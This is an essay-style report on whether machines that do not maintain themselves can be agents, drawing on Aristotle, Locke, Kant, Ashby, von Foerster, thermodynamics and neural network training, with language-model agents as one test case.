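# Agents, patients and machines: can a system that does not maintain itself act?

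## What it means to act and to be acted upon

An agent acts, and a patient, in the philosophical sense, undergoes what an agent does. Some philosophers and biologists hold that a machine undergoes action and passes it on but never originates any, because it does not maintain itself. People have to build, power and repair it. The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that any agency a machine appears to show originates in the humans who created it.

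Whether a system must maintain itself in order to act depends largely on what "act" means. Acid acts on metal without maintaining itself. If that counts as acting, then machines act too, and the claim is false. If acting requires deliberation and reasons, then most machines do not act, but neither do bacteria, which Soto and Sonnenschein count as agents. They need a sense of "act" between these two, and the search for one goes back to Aristotle.

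### Agent and patient in grammar

In "Anna kicks the ball", Anna is the agent and the ball is the patient. Linguists use both words for the roles that things play in a sentence, and these roles stay the same when a speaker rearranges the sentence. In "the ball is kicked by Anna", the ball is the grammatical subject, but Anna still does the kicking. In Latin, word endings show who did what to whom, so a writer can put Brutus and Caesar in either order without changing who stabbed whom.

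Grammar is only a rough guide to what acts and what is acted upon. In "The window broke", the verb is active, but its subject is the thing that was damaged. The older senses of "patient" and "passion" can also mislead. A hospital patient is named from the Latin for suffering or undergoing, and in philosophy up to about the eighteenth century, "passion" usually means undergoing of any kind and doesn't imply strong feeling.

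### Aristotle's two powers

The classical account of agent and patient is in the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle traces each role to a power (*dunamis* in Greek, also translated as "potency" or "capacity"). An active power is a source of change in another thing. The art of building, for example, is in the builder, and the change it produces is in the bricks and timber. A passive power is a source, within a thing, of the changes that something else causes in it. This counts as a power, though undergoing change may look like a lack of one, because the patient also contributes to what happens. Aristotle points out later in the same work that patients differ: what is oily can burn, and what yields in a certain way can be crushed.

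Active power comes before passive power in the order of definition. We can't explain what makes wood combustible without mentioning something that sets it alight, so Thomas Aquinas says in his commentary on the *Metaphysics* that a definition of passive power has to contain the definition of active power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* explains that the two powers also have to match. When something able to heat meets something able to become hot, a single process takes place in the patient, just as teaching takes place in the pupil.

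Aristotle defines active power as a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing considered as other. The last clause matters for anything that repairs itself. In his example, a doctor who cures himself acts as a doctor and is acted upon as a sick man, and he happens to be both. Aristotle also finds powers of this kind in lifeless things such as instruments, and remarks that one lyre can "speak" while another, with a poor tone, cannot.

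### Artefacts and self-movers

So far, a machine could have as many active powers as anything else. But in the *Physics*, Aristotle makes a distinction that causes trouble for machines, between things that exist by nature and things that exist by art. Animals, plants, earth and fire each have within them a principle of motion and of rest. A bed or a coat, as such, has "no innate impulse to change". The wood in a bed falls and rots, but it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrows an illustration from an earlier thinker, Antiphon, who said that if somebody planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Aristotle adds that humans come from humans but beds do not come from beds, and that no artefact has in itself the source of its own production.

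Aristotle's passage is already close to what Soto and Sonnenschein say about machines, but it concerns how a thing comes into being, not what the thing does afterwards. His main examples are beds, coats and houses, which do very little. To apply the passage to a machine that finds its way around a room, one would also have to show that a thing that did not make itself starts nothing.

In the last book of the *Physics*, Aristotle describes a man who moves a stone with a stick. The stick moves the stone, the hand moves the stick, and the man moves the hand. Aristotle says that the man and the stick both move the stone, but the man does so "more strictly", because he could move it without the stick, whereas the stick can't move anything without him. Aristotle distinguishes three roles: the thing that is moved, the instrument that is moved and moves something else, and the mover proper. Anyone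 who says that a machine only passes on human agency is treating it as an instrument, like the stick.

Aristotle thinks such a series must begin with something unmoved or something that moves itself. But self-movers are puzzling on his own principles, because a thing that moved itself as a whole would have to be already hot and not yet hot in the same respect, or teach and learn the same geometry lesson at once. He solves this by dividing every self-mover into a part that causes motion without undergoing it and a part that undergoes it. The whole moves itself only in the sense that it contains both parts.

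According to Aristotle, only living things move themselves. His test is that whatever can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. Fire goes up and cannot make itself go down, so it does not move itself. A falling stone does contain a source of motion, but a source of undergoing motion, not of causing it. He says the stone is moved either by whatever made it heavy or by whoever took away the pillar that was holding it up, though he calls a person who does that only an accidental cause.

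A machine can easily take the place of the stone. The manufacturer gave it its tendencies, and the user who presses the switch removes what was holding them back. On this reading, the maker and the user have a stronger claim to what the machine does than the machine has. But Aristotle's other tests support this conclusion less well. A robot has a controller that sends commands and wheels that turn when they receive them, which looks a lot like a moving part and a moved part. Aristotle compares animals with ships on this same point. A robot can also stop as well as start. It doesn't fit the asymmetry of the stick, at least in the short run, because it goes on moving things after its owner has left the house. It plainly lacks the inner source of its own production, but Aristotle never says why that lack should outweigh the rest.

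Living things in Aristotle's *Physics* do not start their own motion entirely by themselves either. Laraway's *Aristotle's Accounts of Motion in Physics II and VIII* compares the broad account of natural things in Book II with a much more restrictive passage in Book VIII, where animals move themselves with only one kind of motion, locomotion. Aristotle adds there that even locomotion does not strictly start in the animal, since air and food entering from outside help to cause it. If the source of an action had to be independent of everything outside it, no animal would count as an agent for Aristotle.

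### Locke's billiard ball

In the seventeenth century, John Locke asked in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* where people get their idea of active power. He thought that observing bodies would hardly supply it. A ball at rest shows no power to move anything. When a billiard cue strikes it, its motion is "bare passion", something it undergoes. If it then hits a second ball, it passes on motion it received from the cue and loses as much as the second ball gains. An observer sees motion being transferred but never sees it begin. Locke thought the mind gets a clearer idea of active power by reflecting on itself.

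The billiard ball is the clearest example of a transmitter, and anyone who says that machines transmit agency without originating it has something like it in mind. Locke was careful about how much the example proved. He writes that the powers of bodies are "not, perhaps, so truly active" as hasty thought makes them, and says he is explaining how people get the idea of power, not where power originally comes from.

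The picture also fails to distinguish organisms from machines, because no physical thing creates the energy it uses. A bacterium gets its energy from an outside source such as sugar or light, and so, less directly, does a billiards player. If passing on what it has received is enough to make a thing passive, then organisms and machines are both as passive as the ball. Locke could accept this, because he looked for truly active power in minds and in God, but a biologist who thinks that a single cell is an agent cannot. What sets the cell apart from the ball must be something the cell does with the energy it receives.

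### Whether the difference is real

A more radical doubt is that "agent" and "patient" mark no difference in the world at all. Fred teaches Wilma Greek, and Wilma learns Greek from Fred. These look like two descriptions of one event, and it is not obvious why the choice between them should matter outside grammar. The philosopher John Heil takes this view of salt dissolving in water. On his account, salt and water each have a disposition, the dissolving manifests both together, and the habit of calling the water the agent comes from the way people explain and experiment. Timothy Williamson reaches a similar view from logic. He treats Brutus's stabbing Caesar and Caesar's being stabbed by Brutus as one fact, just as the fork's being to the left of the plate and the plate's being to the right of the fork are one fact.

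If the sceptics are right, the question about machines has no answer, since it would be up to the speaker whether the machine acted or the world acted on it. David Oderberg (2025), in *Action, passion, power*, defends the distinction between acting and being acted upon against them. His defence also shows how little it takes to be an agent of the most basic kind.

Oderberg begins by separating relations of position from relations of action. When a fork lies beside a plate, nothing happens between them, but in a stabbing a change comes from one party and takes place in the other. Aristotle likened teaching and learning to the road from Thebes to Athens and the road from Athens to Thebes. Oderberg thinks this comparison is plainly wrong, because learning does not travel back from the pupil to the teacher. Teaching and learning both run from teacher to pupil. They are still different relations,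 because teaching belongs to the person the change comes from and learning belongs to the person it occurs in.

Oderberg then argues, controversially, that the change occurs only in the patient. If it occurred in both agent and patient, he reasons, there would be two changes, as when two apples happen to ripen at the same moment, and no account of how one thing affected the other. He concludes that an agent, in so far as it acts, does not change, a thesis of medieval philosophy that he expects modern readers to find scandalous. The obvious objection is that agents change all the time. A ball that breaks a window slows down, and a teacher gets tired. Oderberg answers that the ball slows because the window acts on it, and that the teacher's fatigue is a side effect of teaching, not part of what teaching is.

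He then offers a test for telling which party is which. In a given interaction, x acts on y if and only if one of these holds:

- x persists and y ceases to exist;
- x persists and y comes into existence;
- y changes intrinsically (in itself, and not just in its relations to other things) and x does not.

A thing acts on *itself* when one of its parts acts on another in one of these ways, which is a modern version of the example of the doctor who cures himself.

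Many ordinary cases seem to be counterexamples to the test. When a block of wood dents a sheet of metal, the metal may well chip the wood, so both change and neither qualifies as the agent. Oderberg replies that these are two interactions, one in which the wood acts on the metal by denting it and one in which the metal acts on the wood by chipping it. He expects such mutual action to be the norm in nature.

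The reply works, but it depends heavily on the phrase "in a given interaction". We can count the dent and the chip as separate interactions only if we already know which body was responsible for which change, and the sceptic says there is no fact about that. Oderberg presents the test as a way of finding agents, not as a definition of them, and he leaves it to empirical inquiry to settle which body is responsible for each change. His case therefore depends mainly on his argument that the change is in the patient alone, and someone who shares Heil's view could still say that dissolving happens to the salt and the water together. The distinction seems safe enough for everyday and scientific purposes, since chemists can find out whether the water pulled the salt crystal apart or the other way round.

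Oderberg rejects the metaphysician E. J. Lowe's proposal that an active power is one that never needs a trigger, modelled on the spontaneous decay of a radium atom. He objects that by this standard water's power to dissolve salt would be passive, because water does nothing to salt until the two meet. He thinks that practically every power needs a trigger, including a person's power to buy an ice cream. If he is right, the fact that a computer does nothing until somebody prompts it does not show that it cannot be an agent.

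### The weak sense and the strong sense

By Oderberg's test, acid that dissolves zinc is an agent, because it changes the zinc. Hydrogen ions in the acid take electrons from the zinc, the metal goes into solution, and the hydrogen bubbles off as gas. The zinc is also an agent, because it changes the acid. Chemists call the acid the oxidising agent and the zinc the reducing agent. A bread knife is an agent with respect to the bread, even when a baker is using it, since Oderberg allows that an agent can at the same time be the instrument of another agent.

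In the weak sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else. Every working machine is an agent in this sense, whether or not it maintains itself. A machine can even act on itself, as a computer does when its fan cools its processor. Oderberg mentions a richer kind of self-directed activity, in which a living thing perfects itself. He says that only living things can perform it, but he does not argue for that here.

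The claim about machines must therefore concern a strong sense of acting, in which an agent is the source of what it does and does it for its own goals. Soto and Sonnenschein take such a definition from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in a particular environment. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) says that with agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. An animal looking for water can fail, whereas a stone rolling into a valley reaches an equilibrium and cannot get this wrong.

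An example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows the difference between the two senses. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he describes a spider walking along the ground and another whose legs make similar movements, to similar effect, because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Both spiders press on the soil and shift grains of it, so both are agents in the weak sense. But only the first spider is moving its legs, since the boy is moving the legs of the second.

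Frankfurt argues that a movement is an action when the creature is guiding it as it happens. He was rejecting the view that an action differs from a mere movement by what came before it, such as a suitable belief and desire. A creature can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may leave the wheel and pedals alone because he is content with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car, because he would step in if something went wrong. The widening of a pupil in dim light is useful, but it is not the person's action, because a mechanism in the eye controls it and the person does not.

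The essay includes the spider to show that guidance by a whole creature does not depend on human thought, since nobody supposes that a spider forms intentions. The strong sense of acting therefore covers very simple animals, and perhaps single cells, as defenders of the claim about machines want it to.

The guidance condition does not yet exclude machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that drifts to the left on a thick carpet will correct its course, and nobody is moving it from outside, as a boy might move a spider's legs with strings. If guidance means correcting a movement while it is under way, the robot has it. A critic will say that these corrections are like the dilation of a pupil, which a mechanism in the person controls but the person does not, and that the robot is only a collection of such mechanisms, with nobody for them to belong to. That may be so, but the spider example does not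 explain what makes a collection of mechanisms into a creature. People who appeal to self-maintenance believe that they can supply the missing condition. On their view, the guidance belongs to the spider because the spider's own activity keeps the spider in existence, and the spider has something at stake in how the walk turns out.

The *Metaphysics* offers another, much more demanding criterion for the dividing line. Aristotle distinguishes powers that go with reason, which can produce opposite results, from other powers, which can produce only one. A doctor's knowledge of medicine can produce health or sickness, for example, whereas a hot thing can only heat. By this criterion, an agent must be able to do either of two things and settle on one of them. Few people would require that of a bacterium, and anyone who did could no longer easily contrast organisms with machines.

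### Moral agents and moral patients

Ethics also distinguishes agents from patients, but its categories seldom match the causal ones. A moral agent is someone who can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, while a moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and most people would say the same of a dog.

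Being a patient in the causal sense does not make something a moral patient. Dough is acted upon when it is kneaded, but nobody has moral duties to it. Similarly, agency in the strong sense does not imply moral agency. Even if a bacterium acts for its own goals, it does no wrong when it gives somebody cholera. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine without consciousness could be a limited kind of moral agent without ever being a moral patient. In this report, "patient" on its own therefore has its causal meaning, and the moral standing of machines is left until it is clearer what they do.

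### What engineers mean by an agent

Computer scientists have their own definition of "agent". Ali Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) quotes it from the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*: an agent is "something that perceives and acts in an environment". The textbook defines a *rational* agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome.

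The textbook definition requires more than the weak sense, because acid does not perceive anything, but less than the strong sense, because it does not specify whose goals the agent pursues. Hossaini, who works in engineering at King's College London, calls the approach "outside-in" because the designer starts from the desired behaviour, gives the program a task and grades the results, much as an employer would. He contrasts it with biology, which begins with cells that already have their own task of staying alive. The definition is meant to guide programmers in what to build, not to settle a dispute in metaphysics, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that machines are agents in the strong sense, or to fault it for failing to show that they are.

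Language-model agents make the question pressing now. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces words. To make it an agent, developers add a second program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a mail account. The model writes the name of a tool and the input for it. The second program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Jesse Gardner and Vladimir Baulin (2025) write in *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* that such systems typically add tools, memory and planning to an underlying model.

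Language-model agents perceive and act in an environment, even if it consists of files and websites, so they are agents by the textbook's standard. Gardner and Baulin would call them "agentic" and reserve "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves. They think the only present examples of agential systems are biological. The distinction is useful, but "agential" is defined to include self-production. It follows from the definition that language-model agents are not agential, so this is no reason to believe that agency requires self-production.

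As Hossaini explains in his editorial to the 2025 reissue, his article and the one by Soto and Sonnenschein first came out in the *RUSI Journal* in 2019, some years before language-model agents came into general use. The articles' argument depends on how machines exist rather than on what they could do at the time, so better performance alone would not refute it.

### Seven test cases

Definitions of agency are hard to compare because each author tends to choose examples that suit their own definition. This report therefore uses the same seven cases for every definition that follows, all of which are agents in the weak sense.

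| Case | What it changes in something else | Does it perceive and act, as the textbook requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Melts wax, heats the air, sets paper alight | No, it has nothing that senses its surroundings |
| Hurricane | Raises waves, flattens houses, cools the sea beneath it | No |
| Thermostat | Switches a boiler on and off | Yes, with one quantity to sense and one switch to work |
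| Bacterium | Takes in nutrients and releases waste | Yes, many swim towards food |
| Virus | Turns a host cell to making more viruses | Doubtful, since it is inert outside a cell |
| Self-charging robot vacuum | Picks up dust, moves light objects in its way | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Edits files, sends messages, runs programs | Yes, in a digital environment |

The flame and the hurricane are among the examples because nobody designs a hurricane, and a flame keeps its shape without anyone shaping it. If having makers were all that kept machines from being agents, a hurricane would be a better candidate than a robot, yet hardly anyone thinks a hurricane is an agent in the strong sense. The thermostat, by contrast, has something like a goal, a temperature that it restores after every disturbance. But whoever turned the dial chose that temperature, and the thermostat is no worse off if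 the room stays cold.

Those who think agency requires self-maintenance use the bacterium as their model agent. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that only cells can show even minimal agency. The virus is a harder case because it also carries genetic material, evolves and spreads with great success, so it can easily seem to be pursuing its own survival. Hossaini distinguishes the two by energy, which bacteria process for themselves and viruses do not. Soto and Sonnenschein say that a virus has no organisation of its own that can produce active behaviour and has to use its host's. Both descriptions of the virus would also fit a computer program fairly well, and any definition of agency that includes viruses will have trouble excluding programs.

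A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does a little to keep itself running. It does not make its battery or brushes, and a person has to replace them when they wear out. The language-model agent does less for its own upkeep than the vacuum, although it does far more that resembles human action than anything else on the list. It usually runs on servers in a data centre, where people supply the electricity and cooling and replace failed disks.

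## Self-organisation, and why it does not make an agent

A machine gets its form from the people who design and assemble it, while a living thing grows into its form. But we cannot distinguish agents from patients by whether they organise themselves or owe their organisation to something else, if we use "self-organisation" as scientists now do. They use it for any appearance of order in a system through the interaction of its parts, without a plan imposed from outside, and in that sense a pan of water on a stove can organise itself. The older sense of the word was much stricter.

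### Motive power and formative power

Immanuel Kant gave the contrast between organisms and machines its classic form in section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), using a watch as his example of a machine. One wheel of a watch moves another, and each is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel produces another wheel, and certainly no watch makes other watches out of new matter. A watch also can't replace a missing part or repair itself when it goes wrong. Its form comes from a maker outside it who had an idea of the whole. Kant concludes that a machine has only motive power, whereas an organised being also has formative power, which it passes on to matter that lacked it.

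Kant's example of an organised being is a tree. The tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, since a tree that repeatedly loses them will die. Corti (2022), in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*, quotes an 1828 lecture in which Hegel finds the same arrangement in animals. Each organ secretes something that other organs feed on, so every organ is both an end and a means. Corti adds that biologists who explain life by its organisation often name Kant as their founder.

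Kant calls such a thing a "self-organising being", meaning that its parts produce one another. He thinks people can't help judging organisms as if a purpose had shaped them, but that this is a guide for studying nature and gives no knowledge of how nature works. Like Aristotle's remarks on beds, the watch passage concerns only where a thing's form comes from.

### Can anything change its own organisation?

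The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no machine can organise itself in the strict sense. He defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes it from each state to the next, a mapping *f* from its set of states *S* to itself. A machine that organised itself would have to change *f*, and Ashby held that nothing in *S* could do that.

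A machine with three states shows why. Suppose *f* sends state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to itself, so the machine stops at 3. Now suppose that reaching 3 makes the machine adopt a new rule, which sends 3 back to 1. If the new rule applies only in state 3, the machine has been following a single rule all along (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1), and *f* was the wrong description of it.

Perhaps the new rule stays in force after the machine leaves state 3, and sends state 1 straight to 3. Then state 1 leads to 2 on one occasion and to 3 on another, so the three states don't fully describe the machine. Something else, *x*, must determine which rule is in force. If *x* is outside the machine, something outside changed its organisation. If *x* is part of the machine, each full state is a pair, a number and a setting of *x*, and one fixed rule governs all the pairs. Adding chance makes no difference, because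 a rule that sets the probability of each next state is still a fixed rule.

Ashby had built a machine that works like this. His homeostat, from the 1940s, had four linked electrical units, each with a needle whose position affected the others. When a needle swung too far, a switch randomly changed its unit's wiring, and did so repeatedly until the needles settled. Someone watching only the needles would have said that the machine had reorganised itself. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's paper, attributes the change entirely to an upper level that randomly reset the lower one.

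Fifteen years earlier, in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) tried to explain how a nervous system could obey strict physical laws and still reorganise itself. He seemed to be taking the opposite side, but the two papers are compatible because a part can acquire a new organisation from the rest of the system while the whole keeps the organisation it had.

This does not help to separate organisms from machines. If the state of a bacterium and its surroundings determines what happens next, or the odds of it, then the bacterium is a machine in Ashby's sense and can't organise itself either. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook on his work, also objects that most people who speak of self-organisation mean an increase in order, which can happen under a rule that never changes.

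Ashby also had a looser notion, which applies to almost everything. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, quotes his remark that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". By that standard, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl performs an act of selection. The notebook points out that the remark doesn't hold for every isolated system, since some chaotic ones never settle into an equilibrium. The looser notion is still too broad to pick out agents, and the strict one doesn't pick them out either, because it applies to nothing.

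### Order at the expense of the surroundings

The physicist Heinz von Foerster began a 1959 address, published in 1960, by claiming that there are no self-organising systems. The address is the first essay in his collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He asks his audience to imagine a sealed universe that contains a system and its environment. If the system becomes more orderly, the environment must become more disorderly by at least as much, because total disorder cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics. For the same reason, a system sealed off on its own cannot become more orderly. If we redraw the boundary around a smaller region that still seems to be gaining order, the same argument applies.

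Von Foerster kept the term "self-organising" all the same, for systems in constant contact with an environment that has energy and order to spare. To measure the order in a system, he borrowed a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*max

Here *H* is the uncertainty about how the parts are arranged, and *H*max is its maximum possible value. If eight arrangements are equally likely, both quantities are 3 bits and *R* is 0. If interactions between the parts then leave only two arrangements, again equally likely, *H* falls to 1 bit and *R* rises to two-thirds. On this definition, a system organises itself while *R* is rising.

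*R* can also rise because new parts join the system and increase *H*max. Von Foerster saw that, by this measure, a bucket seems to organise itself when somebody pours sand into it. He replied that *H* would have to stay the same as the sand went in, so every grain would have to land in exactly the right place and position.

Von Foerster's best-known illustration is a box of small cubes with magnets on their faces. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another, and shaking the box produces no order. If each cube instead has north poles outwards on the three faces around one corner and south poles outwards on the other three, he says, shaking the box produces an elaborate, orderly structure. He called this "order from noise", because the shaking supplies energy but no pattern.

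Somebody had to magnetise the cubes and shake the box, but nobody arranged the cubes, so the structure is self-organised even though its parts are manufactured. A system can therefore have a maker and still organise itself. It can also depend on energy from outside, since von Foerster argued that every self-organising system does.

### Convection cells

The cubes keep their arrangement once the shaking stops, but other kinds of order last only while energy flows through them. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called these dissipative structures. The standard example is a thin layer of fluid heated from below.

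Take a layer of water 5 millimetres deep between two metal plates, at about room temperature, with the lower plate slightly warmer. At first the water stays still and heat passes through it by conduction. The water at the bottom is warmer and therefore lighter than the water above, so any blob that drifts upwards finds itself among colder, heavier water, which pushes it further up. Two things work against this. Viscosity slows the blob down, and heat leaks out of it, so that it stops being lighter than its surroundings. The Rayleigh number compares the push with these two effects:

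*Ra* = *g* α Δ*T* *d*³ / (ν κ)

In this formula, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the fluid expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the plates, *d* is the depth of the layer, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and κ is the rate at which heat spreads through it. Between solid plates, the fluid starts to move when *Ra* passes about 1,708. For the 5-millimetre layer of water, that takes a temperature difference of just under 1°C. Because *Ra* is proportional to the cube of the depth, a layer half as deep needs a difference eight times as large.

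Every small disturbance dies away below the threshold, but some grow just above it. The water can't rise everywhere at once, so it rises in some places and sinks in others, and the layer divides into rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep and turning the opposite way to its neighbours. The temperatures and depth chosen by the experimenter fix the size of the rolls. In a wide, even layer, accidental disturbances determine which way each roll turns. If the experimenter lets the plates come to the same temperature, the rolls disappear within minutes.

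Convection cells are a clear case of self-organisation, but they are agents only in the weak sense, because a flow that dies out below the threshold for convection has not failed at anything. The same is true of the stone that rolls into a valley.

### Testing the shortcut

The examples from the previous section and a hammer provide an easy test of the rule that self-organising things are agents and everything else is a patient.

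| | No evident agency | Behaves as if it had a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organising | Candle flame, hurricane | Bacterium |
| Not self-organising | Hammer | Thermostat, robot vacuum, language-model agent |

If the rule were right, the top left and bottom right of the table would be empty. The flame and the hurricane are the more serious problem for the rule. A hurricane forms when warm, moist air rises over the sea and its vapour condenses, which releases heat and draws in more air. Its eye and spiral bands form without a plan. If a hurricane is not an agent in the strong sense, self-organisation is not enough for that kind of agency.

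The machines at the bottom right of the table are weaker evidence, because one can always attribute their purposes to the people who built or used them. They show that a thing can behave as if it had a purpose without having organised itself. The table can't settle the disputed question of whether such a thing can have a purpose of its own.

The rule is also wrong about patients. Everything in the table undergoes changes caused by other things, even the bacterium, which an antibiotic can burst, so "patient" can't name a separate class of objects.

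Viruses are hard to classify. In 1955, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams mixed purified protein and genetic material from the tobacco mosaic virus, and the parts assembled themselves into rods that could infect plants. The virus particle therefore self-organises in much the same way as von Foerster's cubes, and like them it needs no flow of energy to keep its shape.

Even people who stress the physics that organisms share with hurricanes tend to add a further condition. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (Navarro-Quiroz, Navarro Quiroz and colleagues, 2026) describes organisms as dissipative structures that differ from others in producing and repairing their own components. The review also makes speculative claims about quantum effects in water, but this point doesn't depend on them.

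Luis Rocha, a researcher in complex systems, proposes memory as the missing condition. A hurricane's next movement depends only on its present state and its surroundings. In *Syntactic Autonomy*, Rocha (1999) argues that a system that only follows its own dynamics like this has no real alternatives, and he adopts from Aquinas the idea that an agent is something that can choose. He thinks that to choose, a system needs stored descriptions that stay the same until it uses them, as a cell's DNA does. This would explain why the bacterium counts as an agent and the hurricane does not. But a computer also has stored descriptions, so Rocha's condition gives no reason to exclude machines. It also seems too weak on its own, since a music box stores a tune on its cylinder and doesn't choose to play it.

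### Does a neural network organise itself?

The table puts the language-model agent among things that are not self-organising, and that is open to challenge. Engineers design a thermostat part by part, but nobody designs the inside of a language model in that way. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next, and a program called an optimiser measures the error and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it. The simplest optimisers then change every weight *w* by the rule

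*w* → *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. After a very large number of steps, groups of units respond to things such as grammatical number or the names of cities, though no engineer assigned them these jobs.

People supply the text, the measure of error, the optimiser and the layout of the network, but not the arrangement of weights that results. The magnetic cubes are similar in this respect, so if they organise themselves, the network arguably does too. The comparison is imperfect because shaking pushes the cubes in no particular direction, whereas the optimiser computes each change to reduce a given error. Some other networks are more like the cubes, such as the self-organising maps that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. In these, the unit that responds most strongly to an input adjusts towards it, along with its neighbours, and the training data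 include no right answers.

Rocha calls the mixed case "selected self-organisation". A system with many parts settles into stable patterns by itself, and something outside it selects among them. One of his examples is an external algorithm that chooses the weights of a neural network to get a desired classification. Another is biological evolution, where selection happens through differences in reproduction. If outside selection meant that a network was not self-organised, it would be hard to call organisms self-organised.

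For Ashby, whether a network organises itself would depend on where we draw the boundary. The optimiser changes the network's weights, just as the switches rewired the homeostat, so the network alone does not organise itself. If the boundary also includes the optimiser and the training text, the order does arise inside it, under a rule that stays the same throughout. The answer also depends on whether the model is still being trained. Developers usually fix the weights before they release a model, so while a language-model agent is booking a flight or editing a file, the text it works from grows but its weights do not change.

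Training is best described as partly self-organisation, because the internal arrangement arises without a plan but the standard that shapes it comes from outside. This would move the language-model agent some way up the table, but it would do little to make it an agent, since convection cells are higher still and are not agents.

### Where the standard comes from

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) accept that trained networks organise themselves. They describe a spectrum from structural self-organisation, in which patterns form under constraints from outside, to teleological self-organisation, in which a system generates the constraints itself. On their account, only the teleological kind gives agency.

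They begin with a loop that an agent must contain. The system has to condense the many details of its parts into a few variables that matter for how it works, which they call internal coarse-graining. These variables must then limit what the parts do. They call this downward causation, but stress that it involves no new physical forces. In a swimming bacterium, for instance, the level of a signalling protein called CheY-P summarises a good deal of chemistry and controls how the flagella turn.

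A system can have one half of the loop without the other. A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, but Horibe and Suzuki find no condensing of information in it. A variational autoencoder is a network that condenses data into a few variables and reconstructs the data from them, but in their view those variables don't regulate the system.

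| System | Condenses its own details? | Do the results control the parts? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | No | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes, fully |

A language model has the whole loop but still does not qualify as an agent. Horibe and Suzuki's reason is that training shapes it to match an outside objective, such as its training text or the ratings of human judges, whereas a bacterium's dynamics are organised around keeping its own metabolism going. They express the difference in terms of the gap between how a system really works and an observer's model of it. Training tends to close this gap for a network, they say, but a bacterium can reorganise in ways that no fixed model of it captures.

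The gap is the weakest part of the proposal. Language models often surprise their developers, so unpredictability can't be what separates bacteria from them. Horibe and Suzuki accept that the gap is not just failed prediction, and that an observer could in theory describe a system's workings completely. The distinction then depends on how the system came to work as it does.

Their own evidence makes that history look less one-sided. *E. coli* bacteria turn down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in their usual surroundings warmth signals that oxygen will soon run short. When experimenters reversed the link between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response over generations. Selection changed the population, but no single bacterium learned the new link. A company that retrains a model on new text also changes later versions by selecting among possible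 arrangements, though it does so on purpose, unlike natural selection.

The bacterium still differs from the language model in that its own activity keeps it in existence. This difference depends on what the bacterium's organisation does now, not on whether that organisation came from evolution, a laboratory or chance. Horibe and Suzuki come close to this view when they suggest that engineers who want artificial agents should look for systems that persist only if they maintain their own internal organisation.

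## Energy throughput: how much, and spent on what

A bacterium survives only while it takes in usable energy and gives off heat and waste. That alone can't make it an agent, because a candle flame does the same, and a language-model agent also stops when the electricity fails. If energy matters to agency, the relevant difference must be either how much energy passes through a system for its size or what the system uses it for.

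### The entropy balance

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many ways the smallest parts of a system could be arranged without any visible difference. An orderly system has low entropy because few arrangements would do. Prigogine divided any change in a system's entropy into two terms:

*dS* = *d*ₑ*S* + *d*ᵢ*S*

The exchange term, *d*ₑ*S*, is the entropy that enters or leaves with heat and matter, and it can be positive or negative. The production term, *d*ᵢ*S*, is the entropy that processes such as friction, diffusion and chemical reactions create inside the system. By the second law of thermodynamics, it is never negative.

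A cell in a steady state neither grows nor shrinks, and its entropy stays the same, so *dS* = 0 and *d*ₑ*S* = −*d*ᵢ*S*. It creates entropy as ions leak across its membrane, proteins lose their shape and sugar breaks down. To last, it must get rid of entropy as fast as it creates it, largely by giving off heat. Similarly, a person sitting still gives off about 100 watts of heat through skin at roughly 306 kelvin (33°C), which carries away about 0.33 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. For a sealed system like von Foerster's, *d*ₑ*S* is zero, so the entropy inside can never fall.

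The body uses up free energy, the part of energy that can do work. As much energy leaves the body as enters it, but it enters as food, which can do work, and leaves mostly as heat, which can do almost none.

Some ordered things last without exporting much entropy. A rock keeps its shape for centuries because hardly anything happens inside it, so *d*ᵢ*S* is close to zero and there is almost no entropy to export. Only things with a lot going on inside them have to keep exporting entropy to stay ordered.

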